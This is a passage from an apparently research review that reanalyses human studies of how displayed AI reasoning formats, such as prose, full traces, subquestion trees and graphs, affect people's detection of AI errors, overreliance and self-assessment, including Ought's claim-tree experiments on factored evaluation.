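The gain in accuracy could be smaller because people did worse in the second phase or because they did better in the first. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase. In the text, they report the gains but not the accuracy in each phase, though we can use the agreement rates to put limits on the answer.

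Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI in the first phase by 2 points. If it only made people agree more often, it can't have raised their accuracy in that phase by more than 2 points. Their gain in accuracy between phases was 3.2 points smaller, so higher accuracy at the start could explain at most about 63% of the shortfall. The same calculation for brief reasoning gives 65%. On this assumption, at least a third of the shortfall in each group was a real loss of accuracy in the second phase.

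But reasoning might also have helped people reject some wrong recommendations in the first phase. A better start could then explain the whole difference. Accepting 2.6 more right recommendations and 0.6 fewer wrong ones in every 100 decisions would be enough.

Even so, people shown extensive reasoning almost certainly accepted more wrong recommendations in the second phase. For a yes-or-no decision, we can calculate the increase from the changes in agreement and accuracy:

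extra wrong recommendations accepted = ½(rise in agreement − rise in accuracy)

In the second phase, agreement was 4.4 points higher with extensive reasoning than with none. The table shows what this implies for different first-phase advantages in accuracy.

| Advantage in first-phase accuracy | Difference in second-phase accuracy | Extra right recommendations accepted, per 100 decisions | Extra wrong recommendations accepted, per 100 decisions |
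|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3.2 points | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 point | −2.2 points | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 points | −1.2 points | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3.2 points | 0 points | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Reasoning would have had to make people at least 7.6 points more accurate in the first phase, a sizable gain, for them not to have accepted more wrong answers. The evidence that reasoning led people to accept more wrong recommendations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made their decisions worse overall.

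### When people rely on themselves too much

Giving less weight to their own knowledge can also make people more accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Reasoning that persuaded such people to rely more on the AI could make them more accurate. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, so they might notice less of what they could have contributed.

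People with private knowledge may most need to know what information the AI has. In the experiments reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's, which raised their error by 20–61%. Telling them which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. Steering them to use their private information only to adjust the algorithm's forecast cut the error by 34%.

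Everyone in the hiring experiment already knew which feature the AI lacked, but adding arguments for the AI's recommendation made people less responsive to that fact. For someone with relevant private knowledge, a short list of what the AI considered may be more useful than its reasoning.

### Ten problems and an estimate of the score

People also need to judge their own performance. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logical reasoning problems of the kind used in law school admissions, with an AI that got five right. People had to consult the AI on every problem and could ask it follow-up questions. Afterward they estimated how many problems they had solved, and the researchers promised a small bonus for a correct estimate.

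| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but not scores. This is the study's cleanest comparison because GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups. With groups this large, summaries are unlikely to improve scores by more than about a quarter of a problem. Overestimation was slightly higher with summaries, but chance could easily explain the difference.

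People shown full traces overestimated their scores the most because they solved fewer problems and didn't realize it. Their average estimate was almost identical to that of people who saw only answers. Neither the final estimates nor people's confidence in individual answers differed significantly between the groups, although Fernandes and colleagues write that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance.

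People in every group had little idea how well they were doing. The correlation between their estimated and actual scores was about 0.1 or less. On a 100-point scale, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person's confidence would identify the right one 56–59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neither kind of reasoning significantly changed this. With so little sense of which judgments are likely to be wrong, people won't know which ones to recheck.

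People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more while using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others did. The study had no group that worked without AI, so we don't know how much of the overconfidence came from using it.

Fernandes and colleagues think people may have mistaken a pleasant interaction for good performance. People found the AI more interesting and exciting to use when they saw either kind of reasoning, and those who found it more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more. But they rated the AI after finishing, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. The estimated effect is also small, about 0.14 of a problem.

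### Why the full-trace result is hard to interpret

People who read full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, but the difference may be due to the model rather than the traces. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that reveals its full trace. They chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but gpt-oss-20b may still have written less clearly or made mistakes that were more convincing.

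The full-trace group also had to click a button to see the AI's final answer, while the summary group saw the reasoning and answer together. Fernandes and colleagues added the button to encourage people to think first, and argue that this should have reduced any harm from the trace. That is plausible, but people could also answer without clicking the button. Someone who did so might have misread a long trace and chosen an option that was discussed but rejected in it.

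Another possibility is that traces led people to copy the AI more. Anyone who copied every answer would score five, so more copying would pull the average down toward five. In written comments, 35% of people shown full traces described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those shown summaries. Fewer people in the full-trace group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's (21% against 29%). Both differences fit this explanation, but neither is large enough to rule out chance. To separate the effect of the trace from that of the model, researchers would need to show some people a full trace and others a summary of the same trace, giving both groups the same button or none.

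The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments predicts that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier, which a long trace may not do. Fernandes and colleagues also argue that their result contradicts this account, but they get its prediction backward, taking it to be that explanations requiring more effort will reduce overreliance.

Neither the hiring experiment nor this one asked people to judge subanswers one at a time, which is the main proposal of people who favor decomposition. Chen and colleagues showed people arguments for a recommendation, and Fernandes and colleagues showed them traces or summaries. Judging subanswers might make people use their own knowledge, because a subquestion about sales tax would prompt the shop assistant to remember that clothing is exempt. It might also give people a better sense of what they had checked. But they might instead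 approve a series of tidy steps and become even more confident.

### Explanations that made people less overconfident

Some explanations do improve people's self-assessment. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment in which 149 German real estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. Some agents first saw plots of how an AI generally used features such as living space and year of construction. All the agents estimated how often their own predictions would be within 10% of the real price.

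Agents who didn't see the plots expected to succeed 54% of the time and succeeded 11% of the time. Those who did expected 44% and succeeded 14% of the time. The plots reduced the average overestimate from 43.3 percentage points to 29.3. About three quarters of that reduction came from lower confidence, and the rest came from a higher success rate, which could easily have been due to chance.

A second experiment, with finance and insurance workers predicting whether borrowers would repay loans, found a similar reduction, from 11.8 points to 4.2. Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that people usually judged badly, compared with 3.6 points on loans they usually judged well. So the explanations also helped people see which cases were hard for them, unlike the reasoning in the law-school experiment.

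The effect appeared mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Seeing an unfamiliar approach may have made them wonder what they had overlooked. The researchers didn't assign people to agree or disagree with the AI's approach, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These plots were unlike the reasoning that chatbots display. People saw them before making any decisions, then chose which cases to hand over to the AI without knowing its predictions. The plots described a general approach and gave no reasons for a particular answer. Reasoning displayed with an answer could also reveal a disagreement with the AI, but it gives people reasons to accept the AI's answer too. In the hiring experiment, reasoning made people more likely to end up agreeing with the AI even though they had already made their own decisions.

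### What people can do after the AI is gone

Displayed reasoning can also change what people know after they stop using the AI. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people made decisions with an AI's help. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people picked up flawed strategies and afterward understood less well how to do the task. Measuring only whether people accepted the right answer would make these cases look like successes. For example, if an AI gives the right change for a jacket but wrongly explains that tax applies to the full price, someone who learns that rule could get the change wrong on the next jacket.

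Correct explanations don't necessarily teach people much either. In an image classification experiment, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance while they had the AI's help and made them less uncertain, but didn't notably improve their lasting knowledge. The explanations also made people more likely to copy the AI's wrong predictions.

People may learn more when an explanation addresses the mistake they were likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that only justified the AI's choice with ones that contrasted it with the choice a person would probably make. In the experiment with 628 people, the contrasting explanations improved people's independent decisions without making them less accurate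 while they had the AI's help. For the jacket, such an explanation might point out that many people calculate the tax on $80, but the shop taxes only the $60 the customer pays.

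## Subquestion trees compared with prose reasoning

Researchers can test whether subquestions help by showing people prose and a breakdown of the same problem and comparing how many errors they find with each. Two studies came close to this test, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people who read ordinary prose raised the fewest false alarms and were the best at finding the faulty step. In the other, people who read prose did worst. But the studies measured different things, and neither tested a true subquestion tree.

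### Six versions of the same problem

Lim and colleagues asked 50 students to judge GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. In one format, Least-to-Most, the AI lists up to six subproblems and solves them in order, using earlier answers in later ones. It has access to the original question throughout, as in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' chain-of-thought decomposition. In another, Plan-and-Solve, the AI writes a plan and then carries it out. About half of the displays contained one planted error. For each one, students could name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

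| Format | False alarms | Noticed the error | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Least-to-Most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |

The first two columns count "can't tell" as flagging an error, and the last covers only students who picked a step.

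Lim and colleagues conclude that simple chains of thought support verification better than structured formats, but the evidence is weak for subproblems. Subproblems produced three more false alarms than prose, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. If we include everyone who saw a faulty display, 21 of 24 students named the right step with prose and 19 of 26 did with subproblems, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 110 sound displays per format, instead of about 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false alarms this large.

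If a difference this large is real, it would matter a lot with an accurate AI. Suppose 900 of an AI's 1,000 answers are right and these rates hold. People would wrongly flag about 69 of the right answers when shown prose and 188 when shown subproblems, but would catch about the same number of wrong answers either way.

The evidence about plans is stronger. Students often noticed an error in a plan-based display but blamed the wrong step, and the gap in how well they located errors was statistically significant (p < 0.01). This may be because a plan and its execution describe the same operation, so students could blame either one.

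The design also made errors unusually easy to notice. Each student judged all six formats on the same problem, one after another. Someone who had already read a sound version knew what the answer should be, and could spot an error because two versions differed. This may be why students noticed 92–96% of errors in every format, including the one in which the AI was simply asked for an answer. With so few missed errors, no format could have done much better than prose at detection. An evaluator who sees only one display can't compare versions this way.

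The errors were also unevenly spread across the three sets of problems, which covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in Least-to-Most and a template-based format, so all the faulty prose displays came from arithmetic and logic problems. If the students were divided evenly among the three sets, about 17 of the 26 sound prose displays were about factual questions, while fewer of the sound Least-to-Most displays were. This different mix of questions could explain part of the difference in false alarms. It doesn't affect the comparison between prose and plans, because both had errors in the same sets of problems.

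### What the students preferred

Lim and colleagues also report that people preferred formats that didn't help them verify answers. At the end of the session, students chose the best format for several purposes. The table leaves out votes for the other three formats and for "no difference".

| Purpose | Chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve | Least-to-Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful overall | 11 | 13 | 11 |
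| Detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Identifying where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Feeling confident about whether to trust the reasoning | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Evaluating critically instead of just accepting | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Plans won the overall vote by only two votes. Students preferred prose for detecting incorrect steps, which matched their performance. They preferred subproblems for evaluating critically. Subproblems may indeed have made them more critical, but more critical readers raise more false alarms as well as catch more errors.

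The mismatch is larger for confidence. Only four students said prose made them most confident about whether to trust the reasoning, while 31 chose plans or subproblems. But when they rated each display separately, they gave prose the highest scores for both reliance (4.04 out of 5, against 3.52 for subproblems) and ease of understanding (4.12 against 3.28). The format people prefer therefore depends on whether researchers ask them to choose among formats or rate each one.

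### Four ways to show the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. Each of 125 university students used one of four displays to check ten solutions to grade-school math problems. The solutions had four to seven steps.

The first display was plain prose. The second showed the text one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The third showed each step as a line of pseudo-code, which resembles a computer program but is easier to read. The fourth was a graph with lines connecting each number to the results the AI calculated from it.

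A graph like this could reveal a mistake that a subquestion tree doesn't show. In the jacket problem, the tree gives the sales tax as $8 without showing which price the AI used. A graph would show the tax linked to the original price of $80, when it should be linked to the reduced price of $60.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
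| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did significantly better with each of the three interactive displays than with plain prose. Their performance didn't differ significantly among the interactive displays, and the time they took didn't differ significantly between any two displays.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, however, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than the average with any display. Zhou and colleagues wanted to include nine types of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire people out.

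From the accuracy figures, wrong-answer acceptance (F) was between 18% and 29% with plain prose and between 5% and 16% with the graph, so the graph lowered it. But students may also have rejected more right answers with the graph, and each student saw only one right answer.

Suppose students accepted 90% of right answers (H) with prose but only 75% with the graph. To match the reported accuracy, they would have to accept about 28% of wrong answers (F) with prose and 13% with the graph. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') would be about the same with both, at 1.9 and 1.8. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they would be 81% accurate with either display. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would be 88% accurate with prose and 76% with the graph. These values of H are invented, but they show how a display could do well in this study just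 by making people suspicious.

Students' ability to locate errors is better evidence that the graph helped. The share of their answers that correctly identified the wrong step rose by 19 points. Students who were only more suspicious would have to guess which step was wrong, and with at least four steps, they would usually guess incorrectly. The graph therefore probably helped students find planted errors, though we can't tell how many false alarms they also raised.

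### What else changed on the screen

The graph's structure may not explain its success, because all three interactive displays also kept the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's key numbers and gave each quantity its own color. The list may have been especially useful, since students could compare it with the numbers in each step.

The interactive steps also had these features, but kept the reasoning as text. They account for 7 points of the graph's 12-point advantage over plain prose in accuracy, and 13 points of its 19-point advantage in localization. The rest might come from the graph's structure or from chance.

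Color may not have been one of the helpful features. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that connect facts in a question to the parts of the AI's reasoning that use them. With the highlights, people with limited time checked answers in 47 seconds instead of 62. They also became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion view would predict. If color had the same effect in the math study, some other feature must have more than made up for it.

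The statistics in the study by Zhou and colleagues also need correcting. Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, a statistic of 13.12 with a p-value of 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of displays have separate figures, but one of these, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, is impossible because U can only be a whole number or end in .5. The graph's advantage over prose is large enough that it will probably remain after a correction, but the smaller advantage of interactive steps is less certain.

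### Why prose did well in one study and badly in the other

The most important difference between the two studies is how many of the displays were wrong. If a structured format makes people more suspicious, they will raise more false alarms when half the displays are sound, but judge more accurately when nine in ten solutions are wrong. The same change in behavior could therefore make subproblems look bad in one study and graphs look good in the other.

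The studies also compared different things. Lim and colleagues used a separate prompt for each format, so the wording, length and detail of the reasoning changed along with its structure. They showed every format, including the chain of thought, as numbered steps, so they didn't test whether splitting a paragraph into steps helps. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same in every display, but none of the displays used subquestions.

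Finally, students who saw six versions of one problem missed few errors in any format, so other formats had much less room to improve on plain prose than they did with students who saw a new problem each time. The two sets of results are compatible if interactive graphs help people find errors and lists of subproblems don't, but also if both formats mainly make people suspicious.

### The same features with the AI's own mistakes

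Schröppel's study of self-contained steps is a useful check on the graph result because half the answers were right and the wrong ones contained the AI's own mistakes. The steps made people no better at judging answers than prose did, even though people could click a step to highlight the earlier steps it relied on.

The display also let people tell the AI what was wrong with a step, so that it could rewrite the solution from there. Among people who caught at least one mistake, this feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time with the interactive steps and 60% of the time with prose. So few people caught a mistake that this gap could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that clearer steps made mistakes easier to explain.

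The extra length of the steps may have canceled out the benefit of the links. The mistakes may also have been harder to spot than planted errors, which can turn up in any problem, including one where they are obvious. The AI solved about 95% of problems of this kind, so its wrong answers came from the few that were difficult for it. We can't tell which of these differences explains why the interactive display failed to help.

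Splitting up reasoning may work better if each step comes with evidence. In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) divided questions about a table into single database operations, such as selecting the rows that meet one condition. Their display showed the table after every operation and highlighted the cells that operation used. Human and AI judges usually verified answers more accurately with this display than with explanations from other methods. A reader could check each step by looking at a few cells, which is easier than checking a claim from memory.

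### Proofs and arguments written by people

In 1983, the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the main idea at the top and the details of each part in the levels below. This resembles a subquestion tree because a reader can see what each detail is for.

*Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a 2011 study in which students read proofs in this form. They discussed the key ideas better but did slightly worse on other aspects of comprehension. That could leave an evaluator worse off, because someone can understand the main idea of a solution and still miss the line that makes it wrong.

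Showing how the lines of a proof depend on each other hasn't always helped either. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier videos that used visual annotations to connect each statement in a proof to its premises. Students liked the videos, but their measured comprehension didn't improve.

Kambhamettu and colleagues built a more interactive version. One example is a proof that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A reader can set x to 5 and see the calculations at each step, or set it to 2 and see which step fails. Clicking on a claim shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

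In a study with 16 people, those who used these features answered questions about proofs more correctly and in more detail than people who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proofs. The study tested understanding rather than error detection, but the ability to try examples is promising because it lets readers test a claim without relying on the author's explanation.

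Argument mapping is the closest equivalent outside mathematics. People draw an argument as a diagram, with lines showing which claims support which. In a 2018 study, Simon Cullen and colleagues followed university students who practiced making these maps in a 12-week seminar. The students improved on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group.

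This is a large effect, but the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the students also received individual feedback every week. More importantly, the students made the maps themselves. Drawing a map requires deciding what role each sentence plays in the argument, and an evaluator who receives a finished tree can skip that work. *Mathematical Proofs 101* describes a similar result. Students understood proofs better, without any change to the layout, after researchers trained them to explain each line to themselves using earlier lines or things they already knew.

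### Which part of the format matters

Unlike prose, a subquestion tree splits the reasoning into pieces, arranges them in levels, and may show which pieces depend on which. It is also often longer, and the reader may be able to interact with it. Researchers have barely begun to separate the effects of these features.

The studies of math solutions didn't test **segmentation**, or splitting the reasoning into pieces, on its own. Zhou and colleagues also added color and a list of key numbers, and Schröppel's steps were much longer than the prose. The experiment in which programmers repaired code comes closer to isolating segmentation, but it didn't test whether people could tell faulty code from correct code.

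Organizing an AI's reasoning into a hierarchy seems to help people understand its overall approach, but there is little evidence that it helps them judge the answer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 people and three reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. Two of its displays grouped each trace into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it. People could open a phase to see shorter summaries, then open those to read the original text.

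With the two hierarchical displays, people wrote better summaries of the AI's approach, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for the raw trace. All but one person preferred the hierarchical displays. But people were no better at judging whether the AI's answer was correct. With the raw trace, 17 of 18 people judged correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the hierarchical displays. The problems were too easy to show whether hierarchy helps people find errors.

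Some of the apparent gains in understanding also came from information that the displays provided directly, which is useful but isn't evidence of better judgment. For instance, when people estimated how much of the trace the AI had spent checking its work, their typical error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with the hierarchical displays, which showed the share of each phase.

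The math study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of **visible dependencies**. Its graph and interactive steps had the same color coding, list of numbers and buttons, but only the graph drew lines between quantities. Accuracy was 5 points higher with the graph and localization was 6 points higher, but neither difference was significant. The lines may also become less useful as the reasoning gets longer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one user of a display that connected the steps of long reasoning traces complained that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

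Interactivity can mean different things. In one of the few direct tests of a single feature, the trivia experiment by Sun and colleagues, letting people click to reveal the reasoning made no significant difference compared with showing it at once. Readers who try an example in a proof learn something that wasn't in the original text, so we would expect this to help more. But the proof study changed several features together, so it can't isolate the effect of trying an example.

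None of these studies tested length on its own by changing the number of words while keeping the structure and content the same. It is therefore possible that short, self-contained steps would help people and long ones wouldn't.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses mistakes that an AI made by itself to compare a multi-level subquestion tree with prose. Two other studies include some parts of this comparison.

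*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) compared a branching tree of topics with editable prose. Sixteen people used both to think about ethical dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. They said the tree made the reasoning easier to follow (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2) and made them more aware of its assumptions (6.3, compared with 4.7). But the tree version also paused to ask for their views, which may have drawn their attention to those assumptions. Seven people became more cautious about the final answer with the tree, and seven became less cautious. Since the dilemmas had no agreed right answers, the study can't show which reaction was appropriate.

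*When the Chain Breaks* used errors from real reasoning traces and arranged the steps into nested sections. An automated system marked likely errors and showed which later steps relied on them. One mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace and found that the AI had not reduced the thousands digit after borrowing from it in a subtraction.

The 16 participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. In a separate test, it found 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The study had no group that read prose reasoning, and it reported participants' ratings but not how often they were right. A person who trusted the flags could rate the tool highly and still reject a lot of sound reasoning.

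| Study | Structure of the display | Why it leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | List of subproblems | One level, with planted errors |
| Zhou and colleagues | Graph of quantities | No subquestions, and planted errors |
| Schröppel | List of linked steps | One level, and much longer than the prose |
| Felder and colleagues | Phases and subphases | Almost everyone judged the answers correctly |
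| *Interactive Reasoning* | Tree of topics | No right or wrong answers |
| *When the Chain Breaks* | Nested sections with marked errors | No comparison with prose |

Ought's claim trees have several levels, but that experiment tested whether people can judge claims without seeing the whole argument. The experiment with faulty programs is still the best evidence that decomposition helps an evaluator who can read everything. The main support for using trees to judge prose answers is the argument that smaller steps should be easier to check.

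## Judging the parts without judging the whole answer

In the experiments on trees and graphs, each person could read the whole solution. Factored evaluation instead gives each step to a different judge. Supporters hope that a well-written argument can't sway judges if none of them reads all of it. But in the jacket problem, a judge who sees only the claim that 10% of $80 is $8 will approve it, because that judge isn't shown the discount.

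### Early attempts

Ought began by splitting the work of answering questions among several people. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Ought (2018) estimated that a group took at least one to two hours on a question one person could answer in 5–10 minutes. In a separate relay on programming puzzles, people made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four.

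Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a later game about album reviews, which split up the evaluation of experts' answers instead. A judge who could read only 650 characters and ask up to six questions had to decide which of two experts was honest. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. One such tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no final answer after two months. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

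### Claim trees about film reviews

Ought then tried a smaller version in which experts wrote the whole argument in advance, and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then used subclaims and quotes to build the best case that the claim was true, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined each step.

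Judges never saw the review. What they saw depended on the depth of the tree:

- At depth 0, they saw the claim alone.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with quotes for and against it. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true.

Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100%. The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, a tree had 4.2 steps on average.

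Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim passes only if every step passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of the judges' probabilities for it is above a chosen threshold.

### One tree under the weakest-link rule

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
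- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

That makes five steps, one for each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the main claim. Suppose that a step passes if the 25th percentile of its judgments is above 50%, and that the four subclaims pass easily. (The probabilities here are invented.) Four people judge the last step and answer 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile falls between the two lowest answers, at 55%, so the step passes, and the false claim passes too. If the first judge had answered 10% instead, the 25th percentile would have been 47.5%, and both the last step and the whole claim would have failed.

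A careful judge had reason to answer 10%. The reviewer was excited that the film's artistic view of history was spreading, but none of the subclaims shows that its politics pleased them. Ought's judges overlooked this, and the claim passed. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and no quote could show that evidence was missing.

### How well the judges did

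The table shows Ought's main results. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true. Recall is another name for H, the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

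At depth 2, the procedure accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose this tradeoff because it cared most about keeping false claims out. The tradeoff would look much worse with an AI that is usually right. If 900 of 1,000 claims were true and the same rates held, the procedure would reject 96 false claims and 525 true ones.

These figures are fragile, mainly because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the judgments. For each depth separately, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The depth 0 row shows how much this can inflate the figures. Those judges had nothing to base their judgments on. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they classified only 20 of 51 claims correctly. After fitting, they appear to have perfect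 precision and better-than-chance accuracy.

Other settings give very different results from the same depth 2 judgments. The acceptance rates and d' below are calculated from Ought's figures.

| Percentile of judgments | Threshold | H | F | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 42% | 4% | 1.54 | 69% |
| 25th | 25% | 96% | 64% | 1.37 | 65% |
| 25th | 50% | 50% | 32% | 0.47 | 59% |
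| 50th | 75% | 25% | 16% | 0.32 | 55% |

The settings decide whether the procedure rejects most true claims or accepts most false ones. They also decide whether it seems to tell them apart well or hardly at all. (Ought's discussion lists nine false claims accepted under the third setting, though its accuracy figures imply eight, so F there could be 36%.)

The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. A depth 2 tree received about 32 judgments. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer, so with that setting, one low judgment on one step could make the whole claim fail. If each judgment had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly low, about 60% of true claims would fail.

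Judging one step at a time didn't make people skeptical, either. For most steps the average answer was above 50%, even when the claim was false. The strict rule for combining judgments kept false claims from being accepted, and it might also have worked on judgments from people who had read everything.

The extra layer of subclaims may not have helped. Accuracy was 5 points higher at depth 2 than at depth 1, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, and some depth 2 judges could read more text. Ought concluded that the difference was not significant. The case for factored evaluation depends on adding layers to reach questions that nobody could judge directly.

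Ought also listed several flaws in the experiment's design. Its employees wrote the trees and knew what the experiment was for. They were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, so the results may not apply to other claims. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said they had seen too much.

No group read a complete tree and judged it as one argument, which is the most important gap for our question. The experiment suggests that isolated judges can tell some true claims from false ones, but it can't show whether they do so better or worse than a single reader of the whole tree would.

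### What short excerpts leave out

The mistakes in Ought's experiment show how judging a part in isolation can mislead people. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only those quotes could reasonably picture teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from details elsewhere in the review, such as one activist being a college graduate.

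Ought describes the problem in terms of probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full text, then in cases like this:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim looks likely from the quote but very unlikely from the full review, so the judge made a sensible estimate from the evidence on the screen and was still wrong. A rebuttal could correct this if one short passage were enough to show that the claim was unlikely. But rebuttals were limited to about 200 characters, and the relevant details were sometimes scattered across a 5,000-character review.

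Some true claims also failed. One review praised a film by describing a series of small humiliations that its main character, Ruth, endures before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Under the rule with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, 12 true claims failed, and Ought attributed six of those failures to ambiguous or indirect evidence. Ought expected larger trees to help, but they also give judges more chances to reject a good step.

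### Two kinds of help when the AI is unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a more practical arrangement, in which people and an AI divide up a question. The researchers picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and tested people on 122 of them. The participants were non-experts who could search the web.

Some people answered alone. Others first saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For a third group, the AI split the question into about nine subtasks on average and proposed an answer to each. People in this group answered the subtasks on which the AI's confidence was below 80%. The AI then combined all the subtask answers into a final answer, so this group never answered the whole question themselves.

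| Condition | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Delegated subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. The researchers interpret this as overreliance, which has some support because people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong.

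But the gains differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the asymmetry could be due to chance. People also did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong. On some of those questions, the AI's second suggestion was right, which gave people a chance to find the answer, but they still tended to settle on the first.

Delegating subtasks produced no such asymmetry. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the AI was right and rose by 1.2 points when it was wrong, but neither change was significant. The researchers suggest that people avoided overreliance because they answered subtasks "without viewing model answers directly".

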